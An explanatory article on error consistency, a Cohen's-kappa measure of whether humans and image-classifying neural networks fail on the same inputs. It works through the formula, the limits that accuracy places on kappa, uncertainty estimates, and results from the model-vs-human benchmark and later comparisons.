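# Error consistency between humans and neural networks on the same inputs

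## What is compared when a person and a network judge the same input?

Error consistency measures whether two decision-makers get the same inputs right and the same inputs wrong. The two can be people, computer models, or one of each. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers mostly use it to study how neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting numerical weights on examples, judge pictures of everyday objects. They want to know whether a network that matches people's accuracy also makes the same mistakes.

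A person and a network can have the same accuracy whether they fail on the same images or on different ones. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 images correctly. If both fail on the same ten, they are both right on the other 90. If their failures don't overlap, both are right on only 80, and exactly one is right on the remaining 20. This difference matters a lot when the person checks the network's work. The person knows the right answer wherever the network is wrong if their failures are separate, but is wrong on exactly the images that needed checking if they are shared.

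A person and a network can agree on most inputs just because both are accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two decision-makers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of inputs even if their errors never overlap. Error consistency, written κ, therefore corrects for the agreement that the two accuracies alone would produce.

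### Labels, networks and unfamiliar images

In these comparisons, the person and the network each do a classification task, assigning every input to one category from a fixed list. The dataset supplies a ground-truth label, the category that counts as correct. A trial is one presentation of one input to one decision-maker, scored right or wrong against that label. If the label is wrong, a correct answer is scored as an error. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation images are mislabelled in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most networks in this field. When a person and a network both recognise the object in a mislabelled photograph, their answers are scored as a shared error.

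The networks come from a few families. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and stack the results in layers. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Vision-language models learn from both images and text; one, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images.

Researchers test a network on data that was not used to train it. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, there are few errors to compare. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that people and convolutional networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (with only two human observers). Researchers therefore prefer out-of-distribution (OOD) images, such as line drawings, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs, whose statistics differ from those of the training images but which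 still have a correct answer. Such images also interfere with shortcuts, which are regularities shared by training and test images, such as a typical background, that let a network score well for the wrong reason. It is hard to be sure what counts as OOD for networks trained on huge private collections. CLIP's training data, for example, probably included many greyscale pictures.

Cue-conflict images are a special kind of OOD image in which shape and texture disagree, for instance the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used them to test the suspicion that convolutional networks rely on surface texture. The usual account is that early layers pick out edges and later layers combine them into wheels and windows, and finally into a car. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape,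 out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The ten people in the paper's main experiment had a shape bias of 95.9%, against 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network from 2015.

The ten observers were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Error consistency can't be calculated without a correct answer, so *Beyond accuracy* counted the shape as correct. A network that goes by texture and answers "elephant" is therefore marked wrong under a convention that happens to match what people do. The pictures may also bias the result. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) objects that they seem to contain far more texture than shape. As the researchers faded the textured background towards plain white, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell too.

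### What happens in a trial

The standard experiment comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). The observer chooses among 16 categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). People use these words when they aren't asked to be precise; for example, most people answer "dog" when shown a German shepherd.

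The texture experiments followed the same procedure. An observer sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest, 107 cm from the monitor. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 200. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons in a four-by-four grid. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds, and a session of 1,280 trials took 47 minutes. Observers who were unsure had to guess, and random guessing among the 16 icons gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

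The noise mask is meant to make the comparison fairer. Most image networks are feedforward, so signals pass through them once, from input to output. In the brain, higher visual areas also send signals back to lower ones. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) relies on the "interruption theory", which holds that the mask cuts off processing of the image before this feedback can alter it. In that experiment, the image lasted 25 milliseconds and the mask followed after a 25-millisecond gap, early enough to disrupt feedback signals that take roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds. The standard procedure shows the image for 200 milliseconds, which probably leaves time for some feedback, so it limits feedback but is unlikely to remove it.

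The network receives the same image, but it produces probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, over a hundred of which are dog breeds, and these have to be converted into one of the 16 categories. Researchers use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to find the labels that belong to each category. The categories cover 227 labels, and the rest are ignored. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category and took the highest total as the network's answer. Later papers average them instead, which can change the answer. Suppose a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.4% and each of two elephant labels 15%. Adding gives 40% for dog and 30% for elephant, while averaging gives 0.4% and 15%, so the answer changes from "dog" to "elephant". The case for averaging is that the test contains equally many images of each category, so a category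 should not gain from having many labels.

Comparing errors also requires everybody to respond to the same images. In the 2018 robustness experiments, different observers saw different images, which is fine for measuring accuracy but useless for comparing individual errors between people. Geirhos and colleagues therefore collected new responses to the twelve affected image sets for their 2021 benchmark. The full benchmark has 17 sets and 85,120 trials from 90 observers. The researchers defend testing a small number of people on many trials each, because a laboratory lets them control timing, viewing distance and attention in a way that an online study does not. For most of the distortions, however, the human reference comes from just four people.

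The order of the images matters less, but Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling them for each person. Observers tire and may make more mistakes towards the end, so if everyone saw the images in the same order, fatigue alone would produce shared errors.

### Green's molecular psychophysics

The call to predict responses to single stimuli predates these networks and comes from research on hearing. As Geirhos and colleagues recount in *Beyond accuracy*, David Green argued in a 1964 paper on the consistency of people's judgements in detecting sounds that psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, should aim to predict a person's response to each stimulus. He considered a percentage of correct answers too coarse, and an average over many people coarser still. He called the fine-grained approach "molecular" and the pooled one "molar". He also expected accuracy to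 become a poor way to choose between models of perception as they improved.

By this standard, much of what machine-learning researchers call error analysis is molar. A confusion matrix, for example, records how often each category is mistaken for each of the others. Two systems can have identical matrices, each with ten cats mistaken for dogs, without misclassifying any of the same cats.

Green's standard is hard to meet because people do not fully agree with themselves. Psychophysicists measure this with a double-pass design, which *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies to the task of telling words from non-words. Participants respond to every stimulus twice, often in a different order the second time, and the researcher counts how often the two responses match. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a narrower test that used short questions about everyday situations, such as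 where Chicago lies after someone facing it turns right. Seventy participants were given a second try at the questions they had got wrong. Their first and second answers matched to a moderate degree, more in some question categories than in others. No model can be expected to predict an error from the question alone if the person would not repeat it.

The molecular approach sometimes fails. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) aimed to predict how many actions people would take on a given trial when comparing two shapes in virtual reality. It gave up on predicting this and reaction times because people differed too much from one another on the same trial. It could still compare whether people and the model were right on the same trials.

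### Three questions about errors

Error consistency measures whether a person and a network fail on the same inputs. It requires only that each response be marked right or wrong. The name is a little misleading because the measure also counts shared successes. Geirhos and colleagues kept the name because, when the person and the network are both accurate, their few errors provide most of the information.

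Misclassification agreement measures whether a person and a network choose the same wrong label, using only the inputs that both get wrong. Suppose a person labels a very noisy photograph of a cat "dog", while the network ResNet-152 labels it "bottle", as it did for nearly every image with strong noise in the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. Error consistency counts this trial as agreement because both are wrong, although the two mistakes have little in common.

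To test whether people and networks find the same inputs hard on average, researchers compare the share of people who fail on an image with the share of networks that fail on it. Pooling responses reduces the noise in single responses but hides how individuals respond, so average difficulty can match closely even when any one person and any one network agree only weakly. Suppose 30% of people and 30% of networks fail on one photograph, and 10% of each fail on another. The averages match exactly, but if the failures are otherwise independent, a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen network will both fail on the harder photograph only 9% of the time.

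### Alien errors or converging ones

People who call machine errors alien believe these errors show that networks reach their answers in a way no person does. Geirhos and colleagues came close to that position in 2020, when they compared sixteen convolutional networks with ten observers on each set of altered images and concluded that the two were "likely implementing very different strategies". They reasoned that decision-makers with the same strategy should make errors on the same inputs. They acknowledge that shared errors do not prove a shared strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can return the same list by different steps.

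Others expect the errors to converge as networks improve. The title of *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* already suggested this in 2015. By 2021 Geirhos and colleagues had become more hopeful. They compared 52 models with 90 observers and still found a substantial gap, but in many cases it shrank when the training data grew ten- to a thousandfold. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* extends the argument to language and claims that people and large language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning.

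The disagreement has persisted through several generations of vision models. In *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models trained on web-scale data and uses one human response per image, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper describes the remaining differences as "still quite large". *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) also supports the existence of a gap, but finds that κ is noisy when people have completed few trials and that the existing values are too uncertain to separate one model from another. This is a problem for the convergence view in particular, because its evidence is largely that newer models score somewhat higher than older ones.

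## How is error consistency calculated, and what does a value mean?

Error consistency applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how much two raters agree beyond chance when they sort the same items into categories. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues applied it to two categories, right and wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 images. The person gets 80 right and the network 70.

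| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Here that is 62 + 12 = 74 images, or 0.74.

The expected agreement is what two independent decision-makers with these accuracies would show. If the network's successes had nothing to do with the person's, it would get 70% of the person's 80 correct images right, which is 56. It would also fail on 30% of the 20 images that the person gets wrong, which is 6. They would agree on 62 images in all. (It's a coincidence that both are also right on 62 images.) With p1 and p2 for the two accuracies:

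expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

The person and the network agree on 12 more images than chance predicts. If they had agreed on every image, the excess would have been 38, so κ is 12/38, or about 0.32. κ is 1 if the two succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree only as often as they would if their errors were independent, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails.

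Even a κ of 0.32 can reflect a clear overlap in errors. Here, the network fails on 12 of the 20 images the person gets wrong (60%), but on only 18 of the 80 the person gets right (22.5%).

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that the numerator of this formula is twice the covariance between the two sets of outcomes, where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, both are right on 0.62 of the images, compared with 0.56 expected by chance, and both are wrong on 0.12, compared with 0.06. Each excess is 0.06, and they add up to the numerator, 0.12. Read this way, κ measures whether the images that are hard for people are also hard for the network. The two accuracies also limit how large the covariance can be, so Athreya and Malladi's conclusion that accuracy leaves κ free to vary is too strong.

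### The limits that accuracy sets

A network with 70 correct answers must fail on at least ten images that a person with 80 correct answers gets right, so their observed agreement can't exceed 0.90. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74. In general, the highest possible observed agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. The network and the person must also share at least 50 correct answers, so κ can't fall below about −0.32. Because κ can't reach 1 here, the example's κ of 0.32 represents stronger consistency than it would on a scale that ran up to 1.

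Geirhos and colleagues describe κ as disentangled from accuracy in their main text, but write in their appendix that it "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Both descriptions make sense. When they simulated independent decision-makers, κ showed no correlation with the agreement expected from accuracy, so the chance correction does keep accuracy alone from pushing κ above zero. But when two decision-makers share errors, their accuracies limit how much of that overlap κ can register.

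Differences in accuracy severely limited κ in their experiments. On cue-conflict images, where the shape counted as the correct answer, ten people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%. With these accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.12. ResNet-50's κ with people was 0.068, while people averaged 0.33 with one another. Even the two people whose accuracies differed most, at 62% and 86%, could have reached 0.42. On line drawings the accuracy gap was wider, with 87% for the ten people and 14% for ResNet-50, so κ couldn't exceed about 0.05.

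A reviewer raised this problem when Geirhos and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The reviewer objected that the test images had been designed to be easy for people and hard for networks, and that the gap in κ was smaller for silhouettes, where the accuracies were closer (people averaged 75% and ResNet-50 reached 54%). The reviewer also asked for tests on images that people and networks classify about equally well. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes the low κ between people and networks at least partly to the large differences in accuracy.

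κ isn't informative when there are hardly any errors, even if the two accuracies are equal. If the person and the network are both right on every image, expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so κ is undefined. If only the network is perfect, κ is zero however accurate the person is. For example, a person who gets 80 out of 100 images right agrees with the network on those 80, and the expected agreement is also 0.80. κ is also zero if only one of them is wrong on every image.

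When accuracy is just below 100%, κ is defined but very unstable. Suppose the person and the network each get 96 of 100 images right, about the accuracy that people and convolutional networks reached on ordinary ImageNet photographs. κ is 0.22 if they share one of their four errors and 0.48 if they share two. One more shared error in the original example would only raise κ from 0.32 to 0.37.

κ can also be high for an uninteresting reason. Imagine two networks that answer "bottle" to every picture in a test with equally many images of 16 categories. Both are right on the bottles and wrong on everything else, so κ is exactly 1, although neither answer depends on the picture at all. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* traces the very high κ values between different networks to biases of this general kind, which arise when a decoder turns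 a network's internal activity into a choice. Two networks that share a κ of 0.7 may therefore have less in common than the number suggests, especially on images so strange to them that they keep giving the same few answers.

### κ as a share of copied outcomes

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, by Klein and colleagues, offers a more concrete interpretation of κ. In its model, the network copies the person's outcome on a random share of the images, so it is right where the person is right and wrong where the person is wrong. On the remaining images, it succeeds or fails independently. The model describes only the pattern of outcomes, since no network actually copies a person this way.

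If the person and the network have the same accuracy, κ is simply the share of outcomes copied. The proof is short. Call the share c. The two always agree on copied images and agree at the chance rate on the others, so

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

Subtracting the expected agreement from the observed agreement leaves c × (1 − expected agreement), where c is the share of outcomes that one decision-maker copies from the other. Dividing by (1 − expected agreement) leaves c, so κ equals c. A κ of 0.4 between two equally accurate decision-makers therefore means that they agree as often as they would if one copied 40% of its outcomes from the other and reached the rest independently.

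If the accuracies differ, a mismatch factor enters:

κ = c × 2p1(1 − p1) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p1 is the accuracy of the person, whose outcomes the network copies. In the worked example, the factor is 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84, and c is 0.375, meaning that the network copies 37.5% of the person's outcomes. On the remaining inputs, it is right 64% of the time on its own, which brings its overall accuracy to 70%.

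The share of copied outcomes depends on who copies whom. If the person copies the network, the factor is about 1.11 and the share falls to 28.6%, with κ still at 0.32. Treating people as the source is the natural choice for comparing many networks with the same people. A negative κ has no interpretation in this model, because the share of copied outcomes can't be negative.

The mismatch factor is exactly 1 when the person is right on half of the images, so κ then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people get right about half of the time. Such images make κ easier to interpret but don't remove its upper limit. If the person is right on 50% of the images and the network on 90%, κ still can't exceed 0.2.

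### Why a model that overtakes people can look less human

A network that is more accurate than people makes too few errors to match all of theirs. The table shows the effect of changing the network's accuracy while the person's stays at 80%.

| Network's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible κ | Largest share it can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 63% |
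| 70% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

At 80% accuracy, the network could fail on exactly the same 20 images as the person. At 90% it fails on only ten, so it must disagree with the person on at least ten images that the person gets wrong. The highest possible error consistency also falls faster as the network becomes more accurate than the person than as it becomes less accurate. A network ten points less accurate than the person can reach 0.74, while one ten points more accurate can reach only 0.62.

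Klein and colleagues warn that in this case a network may score as less similar to people because it is more accurate, not because it works differently. Their mismatch factor has the opposite effect here. It is about 1.23 for a network at 90% accuracy, so κ would rise if the network kept copying the same share of the person's outcomes. But it may not be able to, because copying half of the outcomes already gives it ten of the person's 20 errors, and a network with 90% accuracy can make only ten.

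A falling κ therefore does not by itself show that better models have become less human. This matters for recent comparisons, in which many models are more accurate than people. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified after seeing them briefly in a laboratory. People were right on 72% of them, and 34 models did better. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate, at 85%, and had a κ of 0.49. The highest κ it could have reached against a single person of average accuracy is about 0.62.

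The limit explains only part of these results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same accuracy, at 78% and 79%, but their κ values were 0.59 and 0.39. Accuracy can't explain this difference, though some of it may be noise because there were only 80 images.

### Rescaling κ to the range it can reach

Accuracy limits the values κ can take. Veli Safak proposed in 2020 to scale κ between these limits so that it would no longer depend on accuracy. For a positive κ, the simplest version is to divide κ by its highest possible value. In the worked example, this gives 0.32 / 0.74, or about 0.43. The copying model gives 0.375 for the same data, so the two corrections are close when the accuracies are close.

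They give different results when the mismatch is large. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people, and its limit was about 0.12. People had a κ of 0.33 with one another. Dividing each κ by its limit gives roughly 0.55 for ResNet-50 with people and roughly 0.43 for people with one another. That would mean ResNet-50 resembles people more than people resemble each other, which is hard to believe. In the copying model, ResNet-50 copies about 13% of people's outcomes, and people copy about a third of one another's.

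The strange result arises because a network that is right on only 18% of the images reaches its maximum possible κ if people also get those images right. People get most of the images right anyway, so the network easily comes close to that maximum, and dividing by it does not account for the many images on which the network fails and people succeed. Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. On the line drawings, where the maximum was about 0.05, it would multiply any random error by about 20.

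Removing accuracy altogether may also be undesirable. Klein and colleagues regard a match in accuracy as a legitimate part of similarity, and I think this fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since a network that fails on most line drawings differs from people who recognise nearly all of them.

 

It is safer to choose images on which people and networks have similar accuracies, and to report both accuracies with κ when that isn't possible.

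### How many trials a reliable value needs

Even with equal accuracies, κ from a small test is a rough estimate. For the example's κ of 0.32, it is easy to confuse whether the value could be pure chance with how precise it is.

Geirhos and colleagues simulated independent decision-makers with many combinations of accuracies to measure how far κ differs from zero by chance. They used simulation because the confidence interval many papers quote for Cohen's kappa is wrong. With the worked example's accuracies and 100 images, independent decision-makers would produce a κ between about −0.19 and 0.19 in 95% of tests. The example's κ of 0.32 is outside this range, so the person and the network probably share errors.

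Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how much κ would vary if the researcher had happened to use other images. A computer draws 100 images at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates κ for this new set, using each image's pair of outcomes. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values form the confidence interval. In the worked example, the interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, so the resemblance could be weak or fairly strong.

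The interval narrows with the square root of the number of trials, so halving its width takes four times as many. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, it was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which they point out is about as large as the difference between human–human and human–machine consistency in the 2021 benchmark. These simulations assumed a true κ of 0.5, where the intervals are widest. A single comparison on 160 images, the size of the smallest conditions in the benchmark, would have an interval about 0.3 wide. Averaging over many conditions and observers narrows the interval, but Klein and colleagues found that the intervals of neighbouring models in the benchmark still overlapped.

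Small tests also bias κ when accuracy is very high or very low. A person whose true accuracy is 98% will make no errors in about 13% of tests with 100 images. In those tests κ is zero, or undefined if the network also makes no errors, no matter how many errors the two would share in a longer test. These zeros pull the average κ below its true value.

Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 trials per decision-maker and to aim for about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%. At 1,000 trials, the interval would be about 0.13 wide. That many trials fit into a single laboratory session, but the total grows quickly if every distortion at every strength needs its own 1,000. The 75% target conflicts slightly with their advice to use images that people get right half of the time. It is a compromise that keeps observers motivated, because they succeed on most trials,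 and keeps the mismatch factor fairly close to 1 as long as the network's accuracy is similar.

Resampling images does not account for uncertainty from the choice of people. Athreya and Malladi, for instance, resampled their 80 silhouettes but kept the same ten observers throughout, so their intervals show how κ might change with other silhouettes but not with ten other observers.

### What human–human consistency sets as a ceiling

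Researchers usually compare a model's κ with human–human consistency, the average κ over all pairs of people who saw the same images. Some also divide the model's κ by the human–human value. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, does this separately for each condition. Human–human consistency is often called a "ceiling", which suggests that no model could score higher.

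A model can have a higher κ with people than people have with each other. Suppose people share a pattern of easy and hard images. Each person follows it on 70% of the images and succeeds or fails independently on the rest, with the same accuracy in both cases. Two people then both follow the pattern on 49% of the images, and their κ is 0.49. A model that follows the pattern on every image has a κ of 0.70 with each person, because it lacks the individual deviations that lower the κ between two people.

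Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reach the same conclusion for people who label data. Their simulations show that a model can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy and classify by different rules. They say this supports earlier evidence that real systems had exceeded inter-annotator agreement.

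On Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, the ten people averaged a κ of 0.489 with one another. Four models scored higher: GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493), GPT-5.5 (0.510), GPT-5.4 (0.536) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589). GPT-5.4 Pro's score is practically level with the human average, and even the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes that average.

κ also varied widely around the average, from 0.150 to 0.812 among the 45 pairs of observers, so some pairs of people resembled each other less than most of the models resembled the group. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine combined. The average κ was 0.487, which suggests that models gain no unfair advantage from being compared with a whole group instead of one person at a time. The most typical person scored 0.616, higher than any model. The leading models therefore fall within the human range on this test rather than being "more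 human than humans".

Human–human consistency is best understood as the score of an average additional observer. It depends on the images and the group of people. Ten observers averaged 0.33 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49 on this set of silhouettes, so a model's 0.4 would be above the human level on the first and below it on the second. People also tend to have similar accuracies, so the maximum possible κ is higher between two people than between a person and a much weaker or much stronger model. This alone can put a model below the human–human level, even if its errors follow the human pattern as closely as its accuracy permits.

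## Do people and networks fail on the same distorted images?

In 2020, it seemed fairly clear that people and networks do not fail on the same distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with the sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, that then came with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the others included much deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. Ten people had classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings (edges extracted from photographs by computer) and 160 silhouettes. Two people had classified ordinary ImageNet photographs as a baseline.

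On the cue-conflict images, people averaged a κ of 0.331 with one another, while ResNet-50 averaged only 0.068 with people and AlexNet 0.080. The difference between the two networks is too small to mean much, but ResNet-50's errors were no closer to people's than AlexNet's were, even though ResNet-50 is far more accurate on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain. It is recurrent, meaning that signals pass through some of its layers repeatedly. Its designers had called it the best current model of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects, because it ranked high on Brain-Score. Its κ was 0.711 with ResNet-50, an ordinary feedforward network, but only 0.066 with people. Its highest κ with any one person was lower than the lowest κ between two people, so recurrence alone evidently doesn't produce human-like errors.

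Differences in accuracy explain part of this contrast. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were each right on 18% of the cue-conflict images, so their κ with each other could have reached 1, while neither network's κ with people could exceed about 0.12. Under the copying model of Klein and colleagues, which accounts for this difference, the two networks are still more consistent with each other than with people, copying 71% of each other's outcomes.

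The networks tended to fail on the same images even when their designs differed. The pair with the highest κ, 0.793, was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them in different ways. This matters because combining the answers of several networks to cancel out individual mistakes works poorly when the networks all fail on the same images.

### The silhouette exception

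Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet make errors more like people's. ImageNet accuracy explained only 0.1% of the variation in κ for cue-conflict images and 0.3% for line drawings. For silhouettes, it explained 25%, and networks with higher accuracy were more consistent with people.

The silhouettes may be an exception simply because they were the only one of the three sets on which the more accurate networks could reach a high κ. On the cue-conflict images, even the most accurate network was right only 27% of the time, so no network could have had a κ above about 0.19 with a person of average accuracy. On the line drawings, the highest possible κ was about 0.17. The networks found silhouettes easier, with accuracies from 24% to 56%, compared with 75% for people. The highest possible κ on silhouettes therefore ranged from about 0.19 for the weakest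 network to about 0.60 for the strongest.

On ordinary photographs, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less consistent with people, and accuracy explained 21% of the variation in consistency. This evidence is weak because there were only two observers and few errors.

Changing the training images had a clearer effect. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the textures of paintings replace those of the photographs, so that texture no longer indicates the category. On cue-conflict images, κ with people was 0.068 for a network with a shape bias of 21%, 0.098 for one with 35% and 0.195 for one with 81%. Part of this increase arises because the shape counts as the correct answer, so a network that relies more on shape also gets closer to people's accuracy.

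### The model-vs-human benchmark

The 2020 comparison covered only one family of networks, nearly all trained on the same photographs. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues extended it to 52 models, 90 observers and 17 sets of altered images. This larger comparison became the model-vs-human benchmark.

Five of the sets each contain a single kind of alteration: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylised pictures. The other twelve include blur, low contrast, random noise, rotation, false colours and three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble an image locally. Most of these come in several strengths. Seven people classified the sketches and five the stylised pictures. Ten people classified each of the line-drawing, silhouette and cue-conflict sets, which came from the earlier experiments, and four classified each of the other twelve.

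Before the standard procedure, in which each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, the observers took an eye test and completed 320 practice trials on undistorted images, with a beep after every mistake. They could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. These measures were meant to make human errors reflect the difficulty of the images rather than poor eyesight, confusion about the task or boredom.

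To get each model's overall κ, Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ between the model and each person at each strength of a distortion, then averaged over people, over strengths and finally over the 17 sets. They left out the easiest strength of each distortion, which is often no distortion at all, and any strength at which people were right less than 20% of the time. All sets count equally, so the 160 line drawings affect the overall κ as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

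The table shows the range within each group of models.

| Models | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 standard convolutional networks | about 1 million | 40–62% | 0.15–0.21 |
| 8 self-supervised networks | about 1 million | 47–68% | 0.14–0.18 |
| 5 networks from the adversarial-training series | about 1 million | 50–55% | 0.18–0.24 |
| 3 vision transformers | about 1 million | 58–71% | 0.22 |
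| 2 vision transformers | 14 million | 67–73% | 0.21 |
| 6 BiT-M convolutional networks | 14 million | 65–69% | 0.20–0.25 |
| 2 SWSL convolutional networks | 940 million | 68–70% | 0.21–0.24 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabeled images. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with tiny changes designed to fool it. BiT-M and SWSL are methods for training ordinary convolutional networks on much larger collections of images, and Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network had generated.

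The accuracy gap between people and networks had largely closed. The best vision transformer, at 73%, and Noisy Student were both more accurate than people on average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. But Noisy Student's κ with people was lower than that of most standard convolutional networks. CLIP was less accurate than Noisy Student but had the highest κ with people of any network. Its κ was still well below the κ between humans.

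The adversarial-training series shows even more clearly that accuracy and κ can move in opposite directions. All five networks are ResNet-50s. Accuracy fell from 54.5% with no adversarial training to 50.1% with the strongest, while κ rose from 0.178 to 0.240. Adversarial training also made the networks rely more on shape, but it made them more vulnerable to larger changes, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

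### Where more training data helped

Geirhos and colleagues found that larger training sets often raise a network's consistency with people. In a regression over all 52 models, training on a large dataset was associated with a higher κ, and transformers had a slightly higher κ than convolutional networks. Dataset size, architecture and training method together explained about half of the variation in κ.

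The pattern is less clear among similar models, so the amount of training data can't be the whole explanation. A standard ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.208, and the SWSL version, trained on almost a thousand times as many images, had 0.211. A similar BiT-M network reached 0.240 with only 14 million images. The two vision transformers listed with 14 million training images were more accurate than their counterparts listed with one million, but had slightly lower κ values.

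CLIP's lead is also hard to explain. Noisy Student had learned from nearly as many images, so the amount of training data is unlikely to be the reason. Better labels were another possible explanation, since some ImageNet labels are wrong. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The new network was hardly more accurate on altered images, or more consistent with people, than an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's method of learning from images and text together wasn't enough either, because a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 did badly on altered images. The advantage seems to depend on combining this method with a vision transformer.

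The overall averages also combine two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blur), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL networks came close to human–human consistency, and some models were more consistent with people than with standard networks, which Geirhos and colleagues had not seen before. On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not have higher κ.

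The limits on κ would produce roughly this split, since the highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls once it exceeds theirs. So the near-perfect relationship on the five sets is not strong evidence that better models had begun to see as people do, and the flat relationship on the twelve sets doesn't show that they had stopped becoming more humanlike.

Geirhos and colleagues also suggested that the models resemble one another so much because models that learn from the same photographs can pick up the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, changing the training images should alter a network's errors more than changing its design. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different convolutional network trained on the same images, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The pattern held on all five image sets on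 which they tested it, although the difference on silhouettes was small (0.71 against 0.67).

They also predicted that a network too restricted to learn all of these shortcuts should make different errors. BagNet-9 is such a network because it can use only small patches of an image. On silhouettes, its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.14, compared with 0.68 between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. But on cue-conflict images, the same two values were 0.44 and 0.48, so the evidence for this prediction is mixed.

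### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Many of the differences in the table are a few hundredths. The 2021 paper reported κ for each model without confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell which differences might disappear with another sample of images.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* provided the confidence intervals in 2025. Klein and colleagues resampled the benchmark's trials 10,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time, from single conditions up to the final average. The main conclusion, that people were more consistent with one another than the models were with people, still held. The ranking of the models was much less certain because the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, even those of CLIP in first place and the BiT-M network in second.

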